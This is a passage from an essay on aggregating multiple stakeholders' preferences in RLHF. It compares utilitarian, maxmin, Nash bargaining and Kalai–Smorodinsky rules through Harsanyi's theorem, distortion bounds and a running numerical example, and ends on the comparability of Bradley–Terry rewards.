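Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, added an argument that needs no imaginary observer. In Greaves's statement, it has three premises about how to rank lotteries over outcomes:

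1. Each individual's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Society's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, society ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is also better for someone. This is the Pareto principle.

The three premises together imply that society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities, w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ, with every weight positive. The theorem fits language models well because a policy is a lottery over responses. Stakeholder values are averages, so they meet the first premise by construction, and only the second and third are open to dispute.

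Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a simple proof for two people. Each person's utility runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and (a, b) is an outcome worth a to the first person and b to the second. One coin toss gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. Another gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. In both tosses, the first person has an even chance of a or 0, and the second has an even chance of b or 0. Neither person has a reason to prefer one toss, so by the Pareto principle the two tosses are equally good for society.

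Let W be society's utility, with W(0, 0) = 0. Because society also follows expected utility theory,

½W(a, b) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b), and therefore W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

The two people's contributions are now separate. When only the first person's outcome varies, the Pareto principle requires society's ranking to match that person's. A utility of a means that the person is indifferent between the outcome and a lottery that gives their best outcome with probability a and their worst otherwise. Society must be indifferent too, so W(a, 0) = a · W(1, 0). Likewise, W(0, b) = b · W(0, 1) for the second person. With w₁ = W(1, 0) and w₂ = W(0, 1), we get W(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b.

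The proof assumes that any outcome for one person can occur alongside any outcome for the other, which is false when both must share a response. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the assumption harmless because ethics can deal with merely possible cases. More technical proofs do without it, but then the weights may not be unique.

Maxmin must violate one of the premises, and which one depends on whether the developer takes the minimum before or after averaging. Suppose a and b are both 1. A rule that averages the minimum of each outcome scores the first coin toss at ½ and the second at 0, which violates the Pareto principle because each person's prospects are the same in both tosses. MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum of the averages and scores both tosses at ½, but it violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which a mixture of two equally good options is no better than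 either. It scores the actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) equally but ranks an even mixture of them above both.

A defender of maxmin can accept this and reject independence for society. The economist Peter Diamond rejected it in 1967, arguing that when only one of two people can have a good, tossing a coin for it is fairer than simply giving it to one of them. This seems to me the most natural objection to the theorem.

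The Pareto principle also has critics. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that society should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs. Comparisons of model responses reflect both, since someone may prefer an answer only because they wrongly think it is accurate.

### Which weights, and which utilities

The theorem rules out changing the weights depending on which responses are available, as maxmin does. It alone does not rule out X, Y or Z, because each maximizes some weighted sum with positive weights.

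Equal weights need a further premise, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle makes sense only if well-being is comparable across people. Doubling one person's utilities and halving their weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if such comparisons were possible, just as a rational gambler must act as if every event had a probability.

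Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, which would stand even if everyone agreed on the weights. The utilities in the theorem come from people's rankings of gambles, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that equal steps in these utilities are equal steps in welfare. Suppose utility is the square root of welfare. Two people with 5 units of welfare apiece then have a total utility of about 4.5, while two people with 10 and 0 have about 3.2, even though total welfare is the same. Maximizing the sum of utilities would then be a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is.

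Harsanyi replied that Sen would still have society maximize a sum of these utilities while refusing to call them welfare. Harsanyi called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends Harsanyi on other grounds. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to any one numerical scale, so Harsanyi's utilities did not fail to match an established quantity. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) examines replies to Sen that rely on the formal theory of measurement.

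Even if philosophers are only disagreeing about words here, the dispute affects what a developer should add up. Bradley–Terry rewards measure how consistently people choose one response over another, not which gambles they would accept. If treated as utilities, stakeholder 1's rewards of 9, 6 and 3.5 for X, Y and Z imply that stakeholder 1 is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a gamble with a 45 percent chance of X and a 55 percent chance of Z, but nobody asked stakeholder 1 about that gamble. If the developer should instead add up the square roots of the rewards, the totals for X, Y and Z are 4, 4.18 and 3.74, and the utilitarian choice becomes Y.

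### A weighted sum is still a reward

The utilitarian rule also has a large practical advantage. An average of sums equals the sum of the averages, so

w₁V₁(π) + … + wₙVₙ(π) = E[w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)].

A developer can therefore add up the stakeholders' scores for each response and use the total as a single reward model, with no changes to ordinary RLHF. A product of the stakeholders' values can't be reduced to a score for each response in this way, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

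The known shortcut for weighted sums follows from the same fact. The best policy for stakeholder i alone is proportional to π₀ · exp(rᵢ/β), so if the weights add up to 1, the product of these policies, each raised to the power of its weight, is proportional to

π₀ · exp((w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)/β),

which, after rescaling, is the best policy for the weighted sum. It is the weighted geometric mean of the stakeholders' own best policies. Xiong and Singh credit the result to Shi and colleagues, who used it in 2024 to combine trained models during text generation.

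In the running example, let the reference policy give X, Y and Z equally often, and set β to 2, which is much higher than usual but makes the numbers easier to see.

| Policy | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for stakeholder 1 alone | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| Best for stakeholder 2 alone | 14% | 38% | 48% |
| Geometric mean with equal weights | 44% | 35% | 21% |

Picking one of the two stakeholders' policies at random would produce Y only about 28 percent of the time. The geometric mean produces Y more often because Y has a reasonable probability under both policies, while X and Z are each unlikely under one of them. But at a β of 0.1, the combined policy produces X more than 99 percent of the time.

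### What pooled RLHF maximizes instead

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled RLHF follows the Borda count, an old voting method, though it may look utilitarian because it counts every comparison equally. Their version of the Borda count scores each option by its average win rate against the others. If the developer samples all pairs equally often, the pooled reward model ranks responses in exactly the order of these scores.

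Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of utility each from the mention, while the other 20 percent gain 20 points each. The mention raises average utility by 3.2 points, but users prefer the answer without it in 80 percent of comparisons, so the pooled reward model scores the answer with it lower.

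Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking can also be wrong even when the majority prefers the response with higher average utility in every pair. In the running example, suppose both stakeholders choose by the Bradley–Terry formula and supply equal amounts of data. X then wins about 54 percent of comparisons against either alternative, and Y wins 65 percent against Z, so the majority in each pair prefers the response with the higher total. But X's average win rate is 54 percent and Y's is 56 percent, because Y beats Z by so much. The pooled reward model therefore ranks Y first, although X has the higher total.

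This happens because choice probabilities cannot exceed 100 percent. Stakeholder 1 prefers X to Y by 3 points and chooses X 95 percent of the time. Against Z, the lead grows to 5.5 points but the probability rises to only 99.6 percent, so the choices reflect little of the additional strength of preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving less weight to extreme preferences hurts the low-income students, but that a model that favored whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. They also note that pooling ranks responses correctly when individual utilities vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response.

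Wojtowicz and colleagues analyze pooled RLHF assuming that utilities are linear in a fixed set of features, that each query offers two responses, and that the queries in use resemble those in training. They prove that a model that chooses according to its pooled reward scores then gives each person the same average welfare as a lottery that randomly picks one of the people who labeled the query and gives the response that person would choose. In the Pell Grant example, such a model would mention the grant 20 percent of the time and so gain only 0.64 of the possible 3.2 points. When a few people have a very strong preference and almost everyone else has a weak opposite one, a lottery over people can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total.

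Training against the pooled reward model with a typical KL penalty changes this result. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) finds that, for a choice between two responses, training raises the population's preferences to the power 1/β. Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. If 60 percent of people prefer one response, the reference policy gives both equally often, and β is 0.1, the trained policy gives the majority's choice about 58 times as often as the other. It then no longer behaves like a randomly chosen labeler, who would give the minority's choice 40 percent of the time.

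### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with utility differences multiplied by a number s. (They call this number β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The higher s is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer.

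With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ),

even with unlimited data. The bound is about 1.08 when s is 1 and about 2.5 when s is 5, and for large s it is close to s/2.

The proof uses a population in which every pair of responses ties overall. With s at 5, about 2.5 percent of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.5 percent value A at 0 and each of many alternatives at 0.01. The minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority chooses the alternative slightly more than half the time, so A's overall win rate is exactly 50 percent. A's average utility is about 0.025, while each alternative's is just under 0.01, but the data don't distinguish A from the alternatives, so a method can only pick at random.

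Without a KL constraint, pooled RLHF has a distortion of at most the square of this bound, or about 6.4 when s is 5. Gölz and colleagues construct cases with a constraint in which its distortion grows exponentially with s. In these cases, most comparisons are between one of two responses, A or B, and a popular third response that the reference policy almost never gives. The pooled model therefore learns little about how A and B compare with each other. A tiny group that loves B can raise B's score above A's, and the policy, which has to stay close to the reference, then mostly gives B even though A is far better on average.

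*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) shows that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference policy gives. When the two distributions match, a version of RLHF that limits extreme reward scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. The paper's subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", which is fair when developers collect comparisons of their own model's outputs. But a decent approximation can still lose half or more of the achievable welfare when s is large.

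Nash learning from human feedback also achieves the lower bound exactly, with or without a KL constraint. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons, and is unrelated to Nash bargaining. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends its guarantee to many overlapping groups at once by letting the policy depend on a user's group memberships. If half of users value two responses at (1, 0) and the other half at (0, 1), any policy that ignores group membership has an average utility of 1/2, while one that uses it can reach 1.

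The lower bound depends on having too little information about each person. Gölz and colleagues note that enough repeated comparisons from one person would reveal that person's utilities up to an added constant, which is enough to apply the utilitarian rule. A utilitarian therefore has as much reason as a defender of maxmin to want separate reward models.

### When a few people pay for the total

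Suppose a response gives 100 stakeholders half a point each and takes 40 points from another. The total rises by 10, so the utilitarian rule selects that response. Many people find this result unacceptable, and Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats one person's losses and other people's gains as if they all fell within a single life.

Utilitarians can reply that utility already accounts for diminishing returns. A thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so maximizing the total utility of money already favors the poor. If the 40 points fully reflect how bad the loss is, giving them extra weight counts the same thing twice. This reply works against people who confuse utility with resources, but not against someone who cares how utility itself is distributed.

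This objection also requires rewards to measure large losses accurately, and they probably don't. A person who prefers one response by 8 points chooses it more than 99.9 percent of the time. Distinguishing that from a preference of 40 points would take thousands of comparisons, so the reward model is likely to understate the large losses this objection depends on.

A second reply is that a policy answers many prompts, and the people who lose on one may gain on others. For example, a policy might give nine of ten stakeholders 1 point each on every prompt and take 3 points from the tenth. Everyone gains 0.6 points per prompt on average if the loser is chosen at random each time, but if the same person always loses, that person loses 3 points per prompt, even though the total reward is the same in both cases.

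Stakeholders whose preferences are unusual or whose prompts are rare can't count on taking turns. In the earlier example with two prompts, if the one that can favor stakeholder 1 comes up 90 percent of the time, the utilitarian policy gives the stakeholders 0.9 and 0.1, whereas maxmin gives each 0.42. Wojtowicz and colleagues found harm from maximizing the total, which suggests that such imbalances occur in practice.

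The remaining reply is to give some stakeholders priority by weighting their rewards more heavily in the sum. Counting stakeholder 2's rewards double in the running example changes the totals for X, Y and Z to 11, 12 and 10.5, so Y wins. Priority weights keep all the practical advantages of a weighted sum, and people can debate them before training begins. However, fixed weights favor the same stakeholders on every prompt, even when those stakeholders are already doing well.

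A developer can instead add up the square roots of the rewards, which gives more priority to stakeholders who do worse from a given response. This still produces a single reward model, and it picks Y in the running example. But it applies the priority to each response separately. When the two prompts are equally common, it chooses the compromise worth 0.4 to each stakeholder on both, even though taking turns would give each a higher average. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why Harsanyi's theorem allows this only if aversion to inequality between people matches aversion to risk within one person's life. The square root is therefore appropriate only if the stakeholders would rather have 0.4 every time than an even chance of 1 or 0.

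## The case for Nash bargaining

Adding up the square roots of rewards makes a point count for more when it goes to someone who has little. Logarithms do this more strongly. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, maximizing the sum of the logarithms of people's gains is the same as maximizing the product of those gains, which is the Nash rule. The rule was first proposed in economics to answer what two self-interested people would agree on, not to favor the worse-off.

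### Nash's problem and his four axioms

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who can cooperate in several ways, but neither can affect the other without consent. They are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Each values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. Both get zero utility if they don't cooperate. Because they can agree on a lottery, the set of achievable utility pairs is convex.

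In Nash's example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They have no money, so they barter. In Nash's solution, Bill keeps only the box and Jack keeps only the hat, which gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so a utilitarian who took these numbers at face value would leave the ball with Bill. The gains would then be 14 and 4, which have a higher total (18 instead of 17) but a lower product (56 instead of 60). Maxmin would favor Jack more than Nash's solution does. He would keep the knife with probability 7/8, although Bill values it three times as much, and each would gain 6.75 on average.

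Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states Nash's assumptions as four axioms:

1. Pareto efficiency: no other agreement is better for someone and worse for no one.
2. Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the problem unchanged, they gain equally.
3. Independence of rescaling: changing the zero point or the unit of one person's utilities doesn't change the agreement.
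4. Contraction consistency: if some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, it remains the choice.

Only maximizing the product of gains satisfies all four axioms, and the running example can illustrate the proof. Y has the highest product. The third axiom permits dividing stakeholder 1's rewards by 6 and stakeholder 2's by 3, which makes Y worth (1, 1), X about (1.5, 0.33) and Z about (0.58, 1.17).

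No achievable pair can now add up to more than 2. If one did, it could be written as (1 + a, 1 + b) with a + b above zero. Mixing a share t of it into Y would give a product of 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab, which is above 1 when t is small enough, but Y has the highest achievable product, 1. The achievable set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line where their values add up to 2.

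If every point in the square were achievable, symmetry would require equal values and Pareto efficiency would require a point on that line, so the solution would be (1, 1). The real set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so Y is the solution by contraction consistency.

Symmetry is easy to question when stakeholders are groups of different sizes. Kıbrıs notes that without symmetry, the other axioms allow weighted products, in which each gain has its own exponent. If stakeholder 1 stands for 80 percent of users and stakeholder 2 for the rest, exponents of 0.8 and 0.2 lead to a policy that gives X 80 percent of the time and Y otherwise, worth 8.4 to stakeholder 1 and 1.4 to stakeholder 2.

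### Between the total and the minimum

Under the Nash rule, each stakeholder's weight is one over their gain. At Y the gains are 6 and 3, so the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 1/3 and 2/3. The weighted totals for X, Y and Z are then 3.67, 4 and 3.5. Stakeholder 2's Nash weight of 2/3 is between the 1/2 that the utilitarian rule gives them and the minimum of 5/6 needed to choose Z.

Suppose 60 people want response A, 40 want response B, and each values their favorite at 1 and the other at 0. The utilitarian rule always gives A. Maxmin chooses between them with equal probability, regardless of how large the majority is. The Nash rule gives A 60 percent of the time.

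Nash learning from human feedback, which is named after Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to Nash bargaining, would always give A here. In the game that *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes, the players are two competing policies rather than the stakeholders, and there is no disagreement point.

Nash bargaining also comes with a guarantee for each stakeholder. Let V be the values under the Nash policy, with a disagreement point of zero, and V′ the values under any other policy, with none of them negative. Because no small step from V toward V′ can raise the sum of logarithms,

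V′₁/V₁ + V′₂/V₂ + … + V′ₙ/Vₙ ≤ n.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of argument to prove that the Nash policy gives each stakeholder at least 1/n of what they would get under the maxmin policy. The inequality implies the stronger result that each stakeholder gets at least 1/n of the most any policy could give them, because no single ratio can exceed n.

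Neither of the other rules offers this. The utilitarian rule gives the 40 people who want B nothing. In the earlier case with a third stakeholder whom no policy can satisfy, maxmin leaves stakeholder 2 with 1 point out of a possible 3.5. In that case, the Nash rule chooses Y about 89 percent of the time and X otherwise, so stakeholder 2 gets about 2.8.

### From a bargain to a ranking

Nash's axioms select a single agreement. In 1979 the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura derived the product as a social welfare function, which ranks every option, and Mandal and Gan apply their axioms to policies. Three of the axioms are fairly modest. A policy that is better for someone and worse for no one must rank higher, relabeling the stakeholders must make no difference, and if three policies differ in rank, some blend of the top and bottom ones must tie with the middle one. The fourth axiom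 is the most restrictive, since it makes the ranking of two policies depend only on the ratio of each stakeholder's value under one to their value under the other. With at least four actions available, only the product and rules that rank policies in the same order satisfy all four.

Someone who likes the Nash rule for its fairness may not want some consequences of the ratio axiom. A move from (3, 100) to (2, 300) has the same ratios as the move from X to Y, so it must also be an improvement, even though the worse-off stakeholder loses a third of their reward and the gain goes to someone who already had far more.

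Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects that when someone's welfare is near zero, a change they would hardly notice can outweigh enormous changes for others. Raising one person from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the product, enough to justify cutting someone else from 100 to 51. This resembles Harsanyi's complaint about maximin but applies to a narrower range of cases. For example, the Nash rule would reject the earlier trade of 2.99 points for a hundredth of a point.

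As with the minimum, it matters whether a developer averages rewards before or after combining them. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, prefer to multiply the stakeholders' rewards within each episode and then average the results, since a policy that is unfair in every episode can look fair on average. They prove that finding a policy arbitrarily close to the best one for this objective is computationally intractable. The product of average values, which the Nash rule uses here, is much easier to maximize.

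### The pessimistic Nash algorithm

So far the rewards have been known. Zhong and colleagues study the Nash rule when a developer must estimate them from a fixed set of comparisons. They model each of M stakeholders' rewards as a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and response, plus a constant C₀. The features could come from the last layer of a pretrained language model. The stakeholders' weights are all combinations of the same r patterns, where r is much smaller than d.

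The algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate the shared patterns and every stakeholder's own combination of them together, choosing the values that make the recorded choices most likely.
2. For each stakeholder, form a confidence set of all the rewards that remain plausible given the data.
3. Score each policy by the geometric mean of the stakeholder values under the least favorable plausible rewards, and choose the policy with the highest score.

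The third step makes the algorithm pessimistic. Suppose few comparisons in the running example involved Y, so stakeholder 2's reward for Y could be anything from 1 to 5, while all other rewards are known exactly. Y's product could then be as low as 6, so the algorithm picks Z, whose product is known to be 12.25, even though Y still has the highest product under the best single estimate.

Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's geometric mean falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

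C* · √[(r² + d·r²·log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of comparisons per stakeholder. C* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the responses that the best policy would give. Four times as much data halves the bound. The shared patterns help because the term with d in it shrinks as the number of stakeholders grows. With d = 1,000, r = 3, M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, and leaving constants aside, the bound is about 3.5 times lower than it would be if the developer estimated each stakeholder's reward alone. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in the worst case than a constant times C*·√(r/n), which leaves a gap of about √r when there are many stakeholders.

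The utilitarian and maxmin versions of the algorithm have the same bound, so the difficulty of learning rewards gives little reason to prefer one rule. C* can still differ, because it depends on which policy is best under each rule. In Mandal and Gan's setting, the loss from learning a Nash policy grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders, which seems to conflict with this. But they measure the loss in units of the product, which itself grows exponentially, whereas Zhong and colleagues use the geometric mean.

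The constant C₀ makes every value positive so that the product is meaningful. Comparisons don't determine C₀, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different choices may lead to different policies. Adding 10 to every reward in the running example changes the products for X, Y and Z to 209, 208 and about 182, which puts X first. This is the same as moving the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (−10, −10).

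### Choosing the disagreement point

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that a designer has to specify the disagreement point but usually leaves it implicit. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which found that people tended to prefer Nash compromises to utilitarian ones, treats it as a minor assumption because a designer can stipulate it. The running example suggests that the choice of disagreement point matters a great deal.

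| Disagreement point | Its values | Nash policy | Resulting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 0, 0 | Y | 6, 3 |
| Each stakeholder's worst response | 3.5, 1 | 92% Y, 8% X | 6.25, 2.83 |
| A response chosen at random | 6.17, 2.5 | 85% Y, 15% X | 6.46, 2.69 |
| A stakeholder chosen at random decides | 6.25, 2.25 | 77% Y, 23% X | 6.69, 2.54 |
| A reference policy that gives X 60% and Z 40% of the time | 6.8, 2 | 62% Y, 38% X | 7.15, 2.23 |
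| Stakeholder 1 has an alternative worth 5 | 5, 0 | 42% Y, 58% X | 7.75, 1.83 |
| Stakeholder 1 can threaten stakeholder 2 | 0, −6 | X | 9, 1 |

The reference policy is the most convenient disagreement point, since it already exists and each reward model can score its responses. Multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, uses a similar one. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes a method from 2022 that treats every training step as a bargain between tasks, with no change to the network as the disagreement point. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies this method to language models. At each step, the algorithm looks for weights such that each objective's weight equals one over the improvement it gets from the combined update. The disagreement point moves with the model, so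 the final policy need not maximize the product of gains over the original policy.

The reference policy is a flawed baseline because it already favors some people. A group whose views are common in the training data starts with a higher reward, and the Nash rule divides only the gains beyond that starting point. In the table, when the reference policy favors stakeholder 1, stakeholder 2 loses about a quarter of the reward they get from Y.

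A random policy looks more neutral, but random text is gibberish, so in practice the policy must choose at random from a list of sensible responses. Whoever writes the list then affects the outcome. Adding several near-copies of X would raise stakeholder 1's fallback and lower stakeholder 2's.

Not deploying the model is perhaps the most literal meaning of failing to agree. But reward models compare responses with each other, so a developer would have to ask people separately how they value having no model at all. Some stakeholders may also prefer that nobody has the model, and measuring gains from non-deployment gives each of them a veto.

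Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to bargainers whose fallbacks can include threats against each other. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that each player chooses what to do if talks fail, knowing that the final payoffs will be the Nash solution with those choices as the fallback. A player may therefore gain from threatening something that hurts both sides if it hurts the other more. Using each person's guaranteed minimum as the fallback doesn't avoid this hostility, because in a large group that minimum is what someone gets when everyone else tries to make them as badly off as possible, which is a strange starting point for a shared AI model.

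Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider using a random dictator as the fallback, where one party chosen by lot decides alone. I think this is the most defensible of these options for a public model. It gives everyone the same chance of deciding and does not depend on an existing model, a list of responses or anyone's power to do harm. However, a stakeholder whose favorite response is terrible for others still makes the fallback worse for them.

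### When someone cannot gain

Nash considered only cases in which both people could gain. If one stakeholder cannot gain, every policy that leaves nobody worse off gives that stakeholder a gain of zero. The product of the gains is then zero for all these policies, so the rule cannot be used to choose between them.

When stakeholders are completely opposed, the disagreement point alone determines the Nash bargaining outcome. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) gives an example in which people bargain from a disagreement point x on a line, and each person's ideal point is at one end or the other. Any move from x helps one side and hurts the other, so Nash bargaining returns x. If x is at one end, that side gets everything it wants.

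If some stakeholders cannot gain from any available policy, a developer could leave them out of the Nash product and require only that they do not lose. This works when those stakeholders are indifferent, but it still gives a veto to anyone who prefers the fallback to every available policy. A single person who wanted the worst for everyone else could therefore block all progress.

Another option is to measure gains from a point that nobody could prefer. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) uses a "dystopia point" for problems in which the right disagreement point is unclear and may not exist. Each stakeholder's worst available value, shown in the second row of the table, could play this role, even if no single policy is that bad for everyone at once. Anyone who prefers some responses to others then gains from at least one of them, and a policy that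 sometimes gives each response benefits all such people. However, adding a terrible response to the list can change the outcome even if no policy would ever use it.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Contraction consistency is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replace it and obtain a different rule. Let aᵢ be the most that stakeholder i could get from any policy that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. The rule is to maximize

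min over i of (Vᵢ − dᵢ) / (aᵢ − dᵢ).

This rule is maxmin applied to each stakeholder's share of their best possible gain. With two stakeholders, both get the same share. In the running example, the best possible gains are 9 and 3.5, and the rule selects Y 79 percent of the time and X 21 percent. The stakeholders gain 6.63 and 2.58, about 74 percent of the best possible gain for each.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement axiom, individual monotonicity, requires that a bargainer not end up worse off when new options appear and the other side's best possible gain stays the same. The Nash rule can violate this. Suppose three responses are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). The Nash rule picks the third. If a response worth (1, 0.7) then becomes available, the rule switches to it and stakeholder 2 loses 0.05, even though neither side's best possible gain has changed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky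 rule would mix the new response with (0, 1) to give both about 0.77. I find the Nash outcome easy to defend here, since stakeholder 1 gains five times what stakeholder 2 loses, but a stakeholder who had been promised that a better model would not hurt them could fairly complain.

*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the rule to any number of people by applying leximin to normalized utilities. The extended rule therefore keeps a weakness of maxmin, because a tiny increase in the lowest share outweighs any loss to those with higher shares.

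Both bargaining rules also conflict with the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, because neither is consistent with expected utility theory for society (*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, 2026). Like maxmin, the Nash rule violates independence by ranking a 50–50 mixture of two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) above either action, and Diamond's defense of coin tosses applies to it too. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) adds two axioms about risk to standard bargaining axioms and derives the relative utilitarian rule, which adds up the normalized gains instead of taking their minimum or product. This rule picks Y in the running example, where the totals are about 1.29 for X, 1.52 for Y and 1.39 for Z.

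### Bargaining power and just claims

The most serious objection to bargaining rules is that they reward people for being in a strong position. Kıbrıs explains that Nash meant his solution as a description of what rational bargainers would agree on, while others use it as advice for an arbitrator. As a description, it has good theoretical support. If two players take turns proposing a division until one accepts, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. But a rule that accurately describes bargaining also reproduces the advantages some bargainers have over others.

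Nash bargaining, for instance, puts a more risk-averse party at a disadvantage. Kıbrıs imagines a country negotiating to join the European Union. The country wants a high tariff on the EU's exports, and the EU wants a low one. If both sides value the tariff rate t linearly, on a scale from 0 to 1, the Nash solution is 1/2. If the country becomes more risk-averse and values the rate at √t, the solution falls to 1/3, even though the country's claim to a higher tariff hasn't changed.

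A strong alternative has a similar effect. In the running example, giving stakeholder 1 an alternative worth 5 raises their value from 6 to 7.75 and lowers stakeholder 2's from 3 to 1.83. Stakeholder 1 may leave if the model is worth less than 5 to them, which is a good reason for a floor of 5, but Y already meets that floor. The extra 1.75 points reflect what stakeholder 1 could extract by bargaining, and a developer who is not trying to imitate a negotiation needs some other reason to grant those points.

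Companies that could each train their own model might reasonably use their real alternatives as the disagreement point, because each has to consent and can walk away. For a model that serves the public, the same choice would give the least to the people who depend on the model most. The developer can avoid this by choosing a disagreement point that treats everyone alike, such as the random dictator, but must defend that choice on moral grounds, since Nash's axioms take the disagreement point as given.

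## Whether different stakeholders' rewards can be compared

The Nash rule needs only a zero point for each stakeholder's rewards, which the disagreement point provides. The utilitarian and maxmin rules compare rewards across stakeholders, so they need a common scale. The running example assumes one. In practice, a developer fits rewards to people's comparisons of responses, which contain less information about how stakeholders compare with each other than the fitted rewards appear to.

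### What comparison data reveal

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so any constant added to all of a stakeholder's rewards cancels out. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that this constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A trained reward model still gives every response a definite score, but the overall level of the scores is an arbitrary result of training.

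The constant C₀ that Zhong and colleagues add to every reward also "cancels from every BTL comparison" (BTL is the Bradley–Terry model). It can still affect which policy is chosen, so all their guarantees assume it is already fixed. A larger C₀ moves the Nash rule closer to the utilitarian one. The maxmin choice stays the same because C₀ is the same for everyone, but using one constant for everyone assumes something about how the stakeholders' reward levels compare.

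Under the formula, a one-point lead in reward means a 73 percent chance of choosing the higher-reward response for every stakeholder, so the unit measures how consistently a stakeholder chooses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from a more general model in which the chance of preferring one response to another is σ(μ/s), where μ is the difference in quality and s is the amount of noise in the judgment. If μ stands for how much a stakeholder cares about the difference, the reward gap is care divided by noise. If two people both have μ = 6 but noise levels of 1 and 3, their reward gaps are 6 and 2. Someone who cares three times as much as a neighbor, but whose judgments are three times as noisy, gets the same reward gap as the neighbor.

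This ambiguity did not matter in the model's original use. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the Bradley–Terry model and the similar Elo score were originally used to rate chess players, whose performance varies around a fixed level of ability. A chess player who wins more reliably is stronger, but a person who chooses more reliably between two responses does not necessarily care more about them. The usual way of fitting reward models keeps only the score and drops the variation in how people evaluate responses.

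Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices in four datasets. In the two datasets about allocating kidneys and donated food, people differed mostly in the magnitude of their preferences and much less in the direction. A larger magnitude may mean that a person cares more or that they choose with less random error. In the kidney data, people changed their answer on 6.9 percent of repeated questions. These repeats can't separate the two explanations, because the chance of a changed answer also depends on μ/s. The fitting method also penalizes large parameters, and a fixed penalty generally shrinks the rewards of a person with 20 comparisons more than those of a person with 200.

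When the stakeholder is a group, disagreement among its members shrinks the rewards further. Suppose 70 percent of a group always choose response A over B and the rest always choose B. A reward model fitted to the whole group puts A ahead by only 0.85 points, however strongly each member feels. In another group, where every member chooses A 95 percent of the time, A leads by 2.9 points. A utilitarian who adds up the two groups' rewards would give the divided group less influence for a reason unrelated to its members' welfare.

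### What each rule has to compare

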